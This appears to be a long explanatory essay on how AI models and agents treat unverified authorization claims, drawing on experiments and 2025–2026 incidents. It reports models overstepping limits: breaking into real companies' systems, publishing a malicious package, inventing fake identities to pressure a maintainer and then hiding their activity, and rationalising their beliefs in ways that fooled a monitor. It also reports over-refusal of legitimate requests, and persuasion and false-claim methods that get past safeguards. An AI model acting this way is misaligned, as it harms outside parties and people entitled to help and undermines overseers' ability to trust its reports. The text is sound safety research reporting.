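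Such allowances don't help a soldier in a trench who has only a white shirt to wave. He can't present a certificate, and the rifleman opposite couldn't stop to read one. D'Cunha and Vignati say that the digital emblem will complement the painted one and leave the underlying rules unchanged. The law still protects a hospital that has no emblem, but soldiers who get used to checking certificates may start to treat a missing one as permission to attack.

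### Penalties need a name

Penalties can help people who have no credentials by reducing the number of liars. In the earlier example, 45 honest people and nine impostors made a claim, so the odds that a claim was honest were 5 to 1. If the threat of punishment deters six of the impostors, the odds rise to 15 to 1. An agent with B = 1 could then honor the claim whenever L is below 15, without checking credentials.

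Whether a penalty deters someone depends on how likely it is. A forger who stands to gain $1,000 and risks a $20,000 fine comes out ahead on average if the chance of paying it is below 5%. If he is so hard to identify that the chance is one in a thousand, the fine would have to exceed $1 million, which most forgers couldn't pay. Making senders identifiable therefore usually helps more than raising the fine. A signature does this and also makes forgery harder.

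ADEM was designed to make false claims traceable to their signers. An organization that wants others to recognize it by name must record its main keys in public logs, so it can't later deny having used them. If investigators find a hospital's emblem on a military computer, they know who signed the false statement.

Attackers who ignore a genuine emblem are harder to hold to account. Proving that an attacker had seen the emblem would require a record of his check, but covert inspection is designed to keep the hospital from having one. Fainchtein notes this conflict and observes that only the attacker could prove he had verified an emblem. Attackers are willing to check because the check is secret, but that secrecy also lets them deny having checked. A court could still ask whether the emblem was there for the attacker to find.

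The ban on perfidy generally doesn't cover failed attempts, a gap Corn objects to. A company can avoid this gap by disciplining an employee for knowingly sending a false authorization, even if the agent refused it. American law similarly punishes a hoax distress call even when nobody gets hurt.

Prosecutors do catch some forgers. In 2024 two American members of a group called ViLE pleaded guilty after breaking into a federal law enforcement database with a police officer's stolen password. Prosecutors said one had also used a Bangladeshi police official's email account to get data from a social media company. Investigators traced the other partly through an internet address he had also used for his own social media account, and they might have found only the officer's name if he had been more careful.

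Any system that punishes whoever signed a request risks punishing someone whose credentials were stolen. If a burglar gets into a locksmith's verified account and asks how to open a pharmacy's lock, the record will show the request under her name. She needs a quick way to report stolen credentials, and a fair hearing if she discovers the theft too late.

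## Tests of how AI models respond to true and false claims

A company may choose any of these four positions, but its models may not follow it. The strict rule requires a model to answer the same way whether or not someone adds a bare claim. The threshold rule requires it to give a confirmed permission more weight than an unconfirmed one. Researchers have tested models for both, mostly in 2026. In some experiments, models approved a risky action because a note called it authorized, while in others they refused a harmless request because the person asking had stated a profession.

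### Four notes about the same action

*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) describes the most detailed of these experiments. Eleven models acted as monitors, approving or refusing actions that another agent proposed. Hu wrote 40 risky actions that would be acceptable only with permission. One of them, giving a contractor temporary read access to an analytics dashboard, is almost exactly the dashboard request. Another 16 actions were routine, such as restarting a test server that kept returning errors.

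Each monitor judged every action four times, each time with a different note:

- The first note did not mention authorization.
- The second reported a planning agent's claim that the action was authorized, and marked the claim as unverified.
- The third simply stated that the action was authorized.
- The fourth stated that the action was authorized, and marked this as verified.

The table shows how often each model approved the risky actions, in percent. For the nine models with public weights, Hu averaged the probability each model assigned to approving. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-4o-mini run on company servers, so Hu counted their approvals over repeated answers instead.

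| Model | No claim | Marked unverified | Bare claim | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 67 | 78 | 85 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47 | 83 | 91 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30 | 50 | 88 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75 | 9 | 98 | 98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 5 | 60 | 61 |
| Mistral-7B | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 30 | 65 | 88 | 86 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56 | 89 | 100 | 100 |
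| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40 | 6 | 99 | 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77 | 48 | 100 | 100 |

Five of the eleven models clearly responded when a note marked the claim as unverified. Llama-3.1-8B approved 5% of the risky actions with the mark and 60% without it, and Qwen2.5-14B's approval rate rose from 9% to 98% when the mark was removed. The other six models mostly approved the actions despite the mark. Qwen2.5-3B approved 4% of the actions when there was no claim and 99% when there was a claim marked as unverified.

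Every model approved claims with no label about as often as claims marked verified, with a gap of at most six percentage points. By Bayes' rule, an approval from Qwen2.5-14B multiplies the odds that a claim was verified by about 11 when unverified claims carry a label, but leaves those odds almost unchanged when the label is missing.

The experiment measures whether a model acts on a status that someone else has recorded, and five models did so when the status was present. It doesn't prove that models can't tell supported claims from unsupported ones, because the notes gave them no way to check. The word "verified" was only text, and no monitor could look up an owner or a signature.

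A model that followed the strict rule would have the same approval rate in the first three columns, but none of the eleven did. GPT-4o-mini approved 77% of the risky actions with no claim, 48% with a claim marked unverified and nearly all of them with a bare claim, so it approved requests with an honestly labeled claim less often than requests with no claim. The 77% is also a problem, since Hu chose these actions because they need permission.

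The label made some models more cautious about everything. Llama's approval of the 16 safe actions fell from 70% to 40% when the note included the label.

Hu then tested nine models with public weights by attaching similar notes to requests from two existing test collections, WildGuard and ATBench. A bare note that a supervisor had approved the request raised average approval of WildGuard's harmful requests from 16% to 30%, and of its harmless requests from 51% to 73%. In ATBench, approval of unsafe tool actions rose from 53% to about 74%. The note made the models more willing to approve requests in general and did little to help them distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

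### What a summary leaves out

Monitors often read a summary of the events that led to a request. Hu had five models summarize claims marked unverified and checked 60 of the summaries. Between 10% and 13% stated the authorization as fact, nearly all of them from the smallest model. The models dropped the unverified status more often when they shortened notes for an agent's memory. In 250 such notes, the share that lost it ranged from 36% to 90%, depending on the model.

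To measure the effect on decisions, Hu built a chain in which one agent proposed an action, a second summarized the proposal, a third shortened the summary for memory, and a monitor decided whether to approve the action. The chain involved no deliberate deception. With the label intact, the three monitors approved 0% to 5% of the risky actions but refused 47% to 100% of the safe ones. When ordinary summarizing removed the label, they approved 57% to 81% of the risky actions and refused none of the safe ones. Averaged over the monitors, losing the label raised false acceptances from 3% to 68% and reduced false refusals from 68% to zero.

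A better summarizer kept some wording about verification in 98% of cases instead of 59%, but the two monitors Hu tested still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions. Its summaries tended to start by stating that the action was authorized and leave the caveat to the end. Naming a claim's source wasn't a good substitute for giving its status. When the only information in the note was that the requester had reported the authorization, Qwen2.5-14B approved 87% of the risky actions, while a blunt warning cut approval to zero on all three models tested. Hu concludes that a claim's status should be passed along with it as data, like the record of the dashboard message described earlier.

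### Telling a model to be suspicious

One remedy is to tell the monitor that authorization counts only if someone has verified it. Hu tried this on six of the models. The gap between labeled and bare claims disappeared on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B but widened on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Llama-3.1-8B began refusing many safe actions even when the note marked their authorization as verified. A developer who adds such an instruction therefore has to test it on the model in use, with both true and false claims.

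In the two briefing tasks described earlier, Boots got a better result by also giving the agent information that software had checked. Under attack, the agent asked for an unauthorized step in 47.5% of 80 cases. The rate rose to 76.25% when the agent could also see where each report came from. It fell to 15% when the agent received trusted results on whether the evidence supported each claim, along with instructions to check the limits of its permission. In 80 matching cases without an attack, half of which required an approved action, the agent completed the task every time.

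That safeguard reduced false acceptance without causing any false refusals, which Hu's instruction did not reliably do. But Boots changed the instructions and the information together, so it is impossible to tell which change worked. The agent still overreached in about one case in seven, which is why the software around it blocked every unauthorized step, regardless of what the agent requested.

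Boots also tested whether a claimed official role made the agent more obedient, and found no difference. But without approval, the agent already asked for the unauthorized step in all 60 cases when the sender claimed no role, so a claimed role could not have raised the rate.

### A quiz the model wrote itself

In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told five models that the user had helped to develop them. All five correctly replied that they could not confirm this. The researchers then asked each model to write questions that would distinguish a real developer from an ordinary user, and to judge the answers.

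Claude refused, on the grounds that it could not check the answers. ChatGPT asked questions but concluded that it could not verify the user's claim to be a developer, because the answers could show only what the user knew. Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2 each wrote a test, graded it and accepted the claim. The researchers had prepared the answers from public documentation and general engineering knowledge.

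These models correctly refused to take the user's word for one thing, but then took it for ten others. They had no correct answers to check the user's against, so they accepted answers that were detailed and confident. A bank that asks for a customer's mother's maiden name, by contrast, has the right answer on file.

Accepting a claim did not lead the models to give users more access in the tests, although the evidence for two of them is thin. Abbas and Xu asked Qwen and Mistral whether their verdict changed what the user could see or do, and both answered that it didn't. These were self-reports, and the models might have behaved differently. Llama received actual requests for server names, keys and other secrets, and continued to refuse them. It did describe its own settings and hardware as if it could see them, but some of the details didn't match the computer it was running on, so it had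 probably made them up.

The study gives one outcome per model, so it shows that the mistake can happen but not how often. Hu's results suggest how the mistake could affect a larger system. If an agent writes "verified developer" into a shared memory, a monitor that reads the note later cannot detect that the verification was a quiz.

### Labels in a team of agents

Agents that work in teams also receive claims about one another's identity. An orchestrator, the agent that assigns the work, typically receives a label for each helper that gives its model and tier and whether it belongs to the orchestrator's model family. An attacker who can alter the label can pass one helper off as another.

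*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness with 1,890 tasks and 27,826 valid runs from 16 systems. In each task, an orchestrator could consult four helpers, one with a harmful or careless goal and three that served the user. Swapping the labels that marked helpers as part of the orchestrator's family made it get the risky helper's response nearly three times as often. When the orchestrator consulted all four helpers, a safer response was available in 84% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25%.

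When another helper contradicted the risky advice, the orchestrator still acted on it in 72% of cases, on average across the systems. Among recent models, the rate for GPT-5.6-Sol was about 49% in one software framework and 55% in another, and the rate for Kimi-K3 was 92%. This situation was fairly rare, since the researchers counted only 760 runs in which risky advice kept its authority after a contradiction. A high rate also doesn't mean that a model did the most damage, since Kimi-K3 had the lowest score of any system for harm at the end of a run.

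Hiding the labels helped most consistently of the three defenses that Mao and colleagues tried. It enforces the strict rule mechanically, because an orchestrator can't favor a label it doesn't see. Checking before acting helped only when the framework passed enough of the helpers' evidence back to the orchestrator.

### When a true role leads to a refusal

A locksmith might worry that mentioning her trade will make a model less likely to help her. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) tested for this effect in four models small enough for a court to run on its own computers, which would keep case files private. The researchers asked the models 1,000 harmless questions about violence, crime and similar subjects, with and without an opening statement that the user was a defense lawyer or worked for a supreme court.

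Stating either role raised refusals by a factor of 2 to 20 overall. The increase was statistically significant for Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and Apertus. Qwen 3 refused only 21 of the 1,000 questions to begin with and barely changed. The supreme court role produced more refusals on average than the lawyer role. Gemma and Apertus refused fewer questions after an open attempt to switch off their restrictions than after a polite statement of a legal job.

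The effect of the supreme court role also varied by language and model. With the role, Apertus's refusals rose from about 2% to 25% in French, but only from 2% to 4% in German. The researchers also gave the models 1,652 paragraphs from real Swiss judgments and asked for the key information. On this task, Llama's refusals in English rose from 19% to 69% with the role, while Gemma and Qwen refused almost nothing with or without it.

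*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,390 messages written by students at an American competition in which teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. Every student was authorized to do the work, so their claims of authorization were true. The models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3) refused 21.8% of the messages that mentioned this authorization or the competition, and 11.6% of the rest.

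Students may have mentioned their authorization mainly when asking for something that sounded dangerous, which would raise the refusal rate for those messages even if the models didn't distrust the claim. To test this, the researchers rewrote the refused messages without the mention, and the refusal rate for that group fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. So the claim itself seems to account for most of the gap, unless the rewriting also changed something else. The highest refusal rate, 50%, was for messages that combined a mention of authorization with words such as "exploit", but it deserves little weight because, judging by the published percentages, there were only about ten such messages. All three models date from 2024.

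Llama-3.1-8B was in both Hu's study and the legal one. In Hu's test, a note that a supervisor had approved raised its approval of harmless requests from 67% to 80%. In the legal test, a statement that the user was a lawyer made it refuse more harmless questions. The same model reacted both ways, so the set-up must explain much of the contrast, not just how trusting each model is. Hu asked the monitors whether an action was safe and authorized, so the note supplied an answer. In the legal test, users said they were lawyers without being asked, and the model only had to decide whether to help.

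Campbell and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the refusals. An explicit justification may alert a model that a request is sensitive, or models may have learned from training that people who claim to have authority are often lying to get around the rules. That lesson would be reasonable in the example of the thousand people, but it was wrong at the competition, where nobody was lying.

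### Persuasion and newer models

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini in 28,000 conversations, using methods that swindlers use on people, such as appeals to authority and commitment. The appeals raised compliance with requests the model should have refused from about 33% to 72%. The model was small and had no reasoning step, and one of the requests was only for an insult.

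*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same group, asked three reasoning models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, for help making regulated drugs. Across 126,000 conversations, persuasive messages raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Each persuasive message was matched with a neutral one of similar length and tone, so length or friendliness alone doesn't explain the increase. Appeals to authority raised compliance from 25% to 35%. Getting the model to agree to something smaller first raised it much more, from 47% to 83%, which fits what Boots found with an earlier agreement.

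The authority results show that models can respond to a person's status even when the message offers no evidence for it. They are weaker evidence about the locksmith case than they seem, because the messages varied the standing of a person in an invented scene, and the user made no claim about herself.

A result from one model family may not hold in another. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested a sales technique in which someone makes a large request, is refused and then makes a smaller one. The requests were for critical opinions about real institutions and included no identity claims. After refusing the larger request, Claude Opus 5 answered the smaller one 65.8% of the time, compared with 29.3% when Jordan asked for it directly. The technique lowered the rate by 15.5 percentage points on GPT-5.6 Sol and by 23 points on Gemini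 3.1 Pro. The rate also fell on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is from the same developer as Opus 5. Jordan also tried the technique on requests from public test collections that the models had refused, which mostly sought something usable such as instructions or code. No model complied significantly more often with those.

Developers report progress on related problems. OpenAI tested whether models stay within their authorized target when a task is hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI also reports that Astra is better at both handling unsafe requests safely and not refusing harmless ones, whereas Hu's models usually improved at one by getting worse at the other. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 cooperates with misuse less than any other model the company had tested.

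None of these results separates false claims from other kinds of misuse. A model that respects the limits of its task might still believe a stranger who writes that the limits have changed. OpenAI cautions in a correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that seeing no failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

### Nurses and an unknown doctor

People also act on claims they can't check. In *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships* (1966), the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues had a man telephone 22 on-duty hospital nurses. He claimed to be a doctor the nurse didn't know and told her to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug. The researchers had put the drug, a harmless placebo, in the ward's medicine cabinet with a label that gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose. The hospital didn't allow doctors to order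 drugs by telephone, and this drug wasn't on its list of approved medicines.

Twenty-one of the 22 nurses were on their way to give the dose when an observer stopped them. That is a false acceptance rate of 95%, about the same as the rate at which Qwen2.5-14B approved bare claims. When the researchers described the situation to other nurses and asked what they would do, 10 of 12 graduate nurses and all 21 student nurses said they would not give the drug.

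Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the experiment in the 1970s, but used a drug the nurses knew and let them talk to colleagues. In *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders* (1977), they reported that only two of 18 nurses prepared to give the overdose. The comparison isn't exact, because hospitals had also changed. Still, it suggests that people resist a false order much better when they understand the request and can check it with someone, whereas Hu's monitors had no one to check with.

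The callers in Hofling's experiment were all impostors, so the study doesn't show how many patients would have waited for medicine if nurses had refused every doctor they didn't know. A hospital that judged its nurses only by this experiment would want them to refuse every caller, since those who did would pass.

### A test that could settle the dispute

Most of the figures on false acceptance come from small models. The nine models that Hu ran locally in the main experiment have at most 14 billion parameters, and Boots's model was also small. Newer and larger models may write better summaries and read a caveat at the end of one more carefully, so errors that depend on two weak models in a row could become rare. The results from GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3 suggest that size alone may not solve the problem, but those tests used labels on helpers, not permissions from people.

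Invented scenarios have different weaknesses. In Hu's experiment, an action was risky because Hu had written it that way, and nobody was really trying to get a contractor into a dashboard. Hu also chose the share of liars. A model may also recognize a test and behave better than it would in real use, just as the nurses who only read about the telephone call responded better than the nurses who received it.

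The dispute between the four positions also depends on how people behave, especially on whether liars end up making the same claims as honest people. Researchers can't find that out by writing both sides of the conversation.

A better test would give a current agent real work in a copy of a company's systems, with an owner it can ask and a record of permissions it can look up. Some participants would have permission and be paid for finishing their tasks, while others would have none and be paid for getting the agent to comply anyway. All could write what they liked. Researchers could use the permission record to count false acceptances and false refusals, and could also measure the hours lost to checking.

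Four versions of the same agent would then each follow one of the four positions. Some requests would include no claim, to show whether a claim helps or hurts. The test would have to run for several weeks to give the impostors time to learn what works. A separate part would cover requests for information, where there is no owner to ask. For that part, the researchers could recruit locksmiths and people pretending to be locksmiths.

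If honest people and impostors were making the same claims equally often by the last week, the strict side would be right that the claims carry no information. If honest people still made them more often, an agent that ignored them would refuse people it could safely have helped. The results would also show how much delay the strict rule causes when an owner is available. If she usually answers within minutes, there is little reason to take a risk on the dashboard.

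Such a test would need many more cases than most of these experiments had. An agent that believes none of 300 false claims could still have an actual error rate of up to about 1%, at 95% confidence. That may be good enough for a dashboard. For requests where one mistake in a million is too many, researchers would need to test about three million false claims without a failure, which no company is likely to pay for.

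## Incidents in which agents acted on false claims

The false orders in Hofling's experiment hurt no patients, but false claims to AI systems have done damage outside experiments. In 2025 and 2026, such claims helped spies attack companies and governments and helped strangers take over Instagram accounts. In other cases, the people running a test gave an agent false information by mistake, or the agent itself lied.

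### Spies who posed as security testers

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted an espionage campaign. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, which summarized the disclosure, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude model against about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently.

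The group had presented the work as defensive testing by a cybersecurity firm. This claim of benign intent was plausible, since real firms attack their clients' systems to find weaknesses. It also implied that the targets had authorized the work, because testers need the system owner's permission. Nobody asked the targets, any of which could have said that they had not hired the group.

A model working on one target had little evidence that the story was false. A security firm can easily have thirty clients, and an honest tester's requests look much like an attacker's. Anthropic was better placed than the model to notice a pattern because it could look across conversations and accounts.

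Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the company's response, which included banning the accounts and improving its detection of such attacks. The following April, Anthropic introduced a verification program that would make it harder to lie in this way.

### An account recovery tool that accepted any address

On May 31, 2026, Meta discovered that strangers were using an AI-assisted support tool to take over Instagram accounts. The tool can email a password reset link to people who are locked out. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, the system didn't properly check that the email address someone gave was the one on the account. A stranger could therefore receive the link, reset the password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires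 a second proof of identity.

Each stranger was in effect claiming to own the account. Meta's records already listed a different address, which was evidence against the claim. Comparing the two addresses would not have required judging anyone's honesty.

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected and date the breach to April 17, six weeks before Meta discovered it. The true number may be lower. According to SecurityWeek, Meta counted every account without two-factor authentication that someone had probably accessed after a reset through the tool, and in some cases that person may have been the real owner.

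In the best-known cases, it is less certain that the hackers used Meta's AI support chatbot. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that pro-Iranian images briefly appeared on the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior Space Force official after instructions for tricking the chatbot spread on Telegram. According to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026), Meta confirmed that someone had hacked the Obama account but did not explain how. Engadget linked that hack to the chatbot because of the timing.

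According to news reports, hackers fooled Meta's chatbot. Meta blames a bug in a separate part of the code and says the tool worked as intended. If so, the incident shows little about how readily the model accepts false claims. The remedy is the same either way, because a system that can reset anyone's password shouldn't do so on the basis of an unverified claim. Like the compiler at Tymshare, the system was a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

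Meta switched the tool off the same day, cancelled the outstanding links and made the owners of affected accounts prove their identity again. It promised to fix the check before relaunching the tool, and began reviewing account recovery on its other platforms. In the meantime, honest people who were locked out of Instagram could not use the tool either.

### Models told that they were in a simulation

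Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in an environment built by its testing partner Irregular let them reach the real internet.

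The false statement came from the people running the test, who believed it and were authorized to instruct the model. Neither a rule against trusting strangers nor a signature on the prompt would have helped.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes the case that worried it most. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security companies that scan new packages in isolation. But one system leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's live database.

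The model had plenty of evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic later showed each piece of output from the incident individually to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labeled only three pieces, about 1%, that way. At one point it wrote that PyPI seemed to be real and that publishing there would be wrong if so. In its next step, it decided that the internet was probably simulated.

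Anthropic suggests that one reason for this is that many of its training environments really are simulations, so a model that is unsure may lean toward concluding that it is in one. In terms of the threshold rule, the claim had a high p. But if attacking a stranger's company is 100 times as bad as failing an exercise, a model should be more than 99% sure that it is in an exercise before it goes ahead.

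The model also changed its estimates to suit its plan, and an agent that does this can pass any probability threshold. When Anthropic paused a copy of the transcript and asked for the probability that the target was real, Mythos 5 answered 5%. When asked why it was continuing in that case, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to between 1 and 2%, or less.

Anthropic reran the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. The model gave up its original route only when the output included an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated place to publish the package instead.

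The model stopped immediately in 90% of reruns when the last thing it had read was a reminder of which systems the task covered, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. A correction at the start of a long task may therefore have little effect by the end.

### A permission nobody gave

Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it had reached a real company's website, but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise because its name was nearly the same as the fictional target's and the model could reach its site. The model then downloaded user data and deleted at least one account, although nobody had told it that it could attack this company.

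When Anthropic asked the model at various points whether it was authorized, it answered yes 75% of the time and said it was unsure the rest of the time. When Anthropic asked who had given the permission and whether it covered a real company's system, the model admitted every time that it had no such permission.

Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident after adding new information. The table shows how often, in percent, the model went on to use the real company's system. Intrusive actions include changing data and trying to get around a login.

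| Information added | Only read pages or data | Intrusive actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 21 |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 50 | 17 |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 21 | 2 |
| An instruction from the operator forbidding access | 0 | 0 |

Statements about permission made a difference, but proof that the company was real made almost none, since the model already had that information. The model mostly respected the company's own notice without proof that it was genuine. That was sensible, because a false notice would have wasted only a little of the model's time.

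### Tasks that the models could not finish

In the other two incidents, the models had lost their original target. One model, which Anthropic describes only as an internal research model, was working on a machine that shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model then spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was in a sealed copy of the whole internet. It broke into one outside system before it recognized a real company's name and stopped. Its decision to stop may have been luck, because it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns from that point.

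Anthropic then tried giving this model a command for ending a broken task without penalty. The model used it in every rerun, within four turns of losing its target. In a different incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to give up after accidentally making its target unreachable. The abort command didn't work, and neither did seven later attempts to quit. The model then broke into another organization's machine and read one person's private information.

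At least two checks were missing besides the one on the internet connection. None of the prompts listed which systems the models could attack, and a model given an impossible task had no working way to stop.

### Taking a model's word for what it believed

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. By September, it had come to think that the models' reasoning was biased toward whatever let them continue, and it regretted using what Claude had written to make strong claims about what Claude believed.

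One of Anthropic's monitoring systems would have made the same mistake. Given the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing was real. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Hu's monitors had similarly approved actions because a note called them authorized, but here the unsupported statement came from the agent being monitored.

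Anthropic has since added tests with impossible tasks and monitors that halt a run when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet. It also set requirements for outside partners who test unreleased models without the usual safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes much of this work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is investigating the incidents independently.

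In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%, and only after stating that their surroundings were fake, which this time was true. Anthropic is unsure how much these rates reveal about real-world behavior.

### Acting as if the effects are real

A model could avoid some of these mistakes without working out whether it is in a simulation. In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI asked models to act as if their side effects were real "even if likely operating within simulations, training, or evaluation contexts". That wording covered what a model might guess for itself, while the current rule, as Mowshowitz quotes it, also covers what others tell it. Both versions make an exception for explicit instructions.

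Under this rule, Mythos 5 would have had to consider what its package would do on the real PyPI, however confident it was that PyPI was fake, which is the same as working out L as if the claim were false. Anthropic gives Claude similar advice in Claude's constitution. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a line from it calling it "prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real".

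The exception would not have excused the models in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic had told them something false about their surroundings but had not told them to disregard side effects. "Nothing here is real, so ignore side effects" would be an explicit instruction, but an evaluator who wrote it could be just as wrong about the internet connection.

The rule also has a drawback, because a model that treats every practice machine as a real company's server may refuse the exercise. Evaluators can reduce that problem by naming the machines the model may attack and ruling out everything else. This limit still holds if someone misconfigures the network, whereas a statement that there is no internet would become false. Evaluators also have less need to tell models things that may be untrue, a practice that could teach models to doubt their developers.

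### Agents that invented people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found agents making false claims of their own. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

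In the worst incident, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under another name.

The fake identities made it seem that several people wanted the change. The maintainer could tell from the code that it was malicious, without having to check who they were, and refused to approve it. A member of the public who suspected the code had opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no real-world harm, but judged that several cases came close because avoiding harm depended on people being alert.

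Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise without exceeding its limits. But some agents exceeded them even when they had what they needed to solve it properly. AISI also hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't been clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction.

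The restraints that help keep soldiers and employees honest work poorly on an agent whose run is about to end, because it has no job to lose and won't need anyone's trust afterward. Its false identities can also outlast it. One agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used its accounts. A penalty therefore has to fall on whoever runs the agent, who may not know about the lie until someone complains.

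AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behavior began, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring because nobody had set up monitoring for the exercise itself. AISI is now adding real-time monitoring, tighter limits on internet access and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left there and notify the users the agent had contacted.

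AISI can't yet tell when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. It declined interview requests from Scientific American, so the public account so far comes mainly from AISI itself. It plans to have METR review the incident too.

### What a list of incidents leaves out

The same behavior can look rare or common, depending on which runs are counted. Anthropic's July search of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. In the simulated version of the exercise, where the task was impossible, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in about four runs out of five. The first rate is low partly because few models were in that situation. The second is probably higher than a fixed exercise would produce, because Anthropic used an automated auditor that tries to bring out bad behavior.

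In AISI's tests, nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) led to unsanctioned actions, compared with one of 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates come from one hard exercise with the usual filters switched off, so they, too, don't measure how often an agent arranging someone's travel will invent a person.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in evaluations and in comparable real use, on long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was meant to test changed the results substantially, and right and wrong descriptions changed them in opposite directions. Incidents in tests may therefore exaggerate how often agents misbehave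 elsewhere, at least on tasks like these.

According to cheema, Anthropic has published little about the size of this effect in its latest models. The company found signs in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 that awareness of being tested had shaped one of the model's choices, but it gave little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

With claims from strangers, the comparison is even harder, because nobody reports an honest claim that an agent honored. A contractor with real permission gets into the dashboard and starts work. Suppose an agent honored ten false claims last year. If it honored 200 claims in total, 5% were false and the company should probably tighten its rules, but if it honored 20,000, only 0.05% were false and a stricter rule might do more harm than good. The list of incidents would contain the same ten entries either way. Meta's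 figure of 20,225 also doesn't include the honest people who used the same tool to get back into their accounts.

Some false acceptances are missing from the list because a careful impostor leaves no trace. False refusals are missing too. If a model turns away an honest locksmith, she calls a colleague or gives up, and the refusal is not publicly reported. Anyone who judges trust by incident reports alone will therefore see the harm it does and miss its benefits.

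A company can get a better estimate from its own records. If its agent logs every authorization claim it honors, staff can pick 300 at random each quarter and ask the people who could have given permission whether they did. If 15 are false, the rate is about 5%, give or take two or three percentage points. Checking a sample of refused claims as well would show how often the agent rejects true ones, since colleagues are unlikely to report those rejections as security incidents.

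## Whether distrust destroys the signal

A company that samples its refused claims can estimate how many honest people its agent turned away, but not what those people did next. Some may stop mentioning their permission because it never helps. If liars keep making claims, a larger share of the claims will be false, and the agent will have better grounds for refusing them. Each refusal then also hurts honest people who haven't asked yet.

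### How a few more fakes can end a signal

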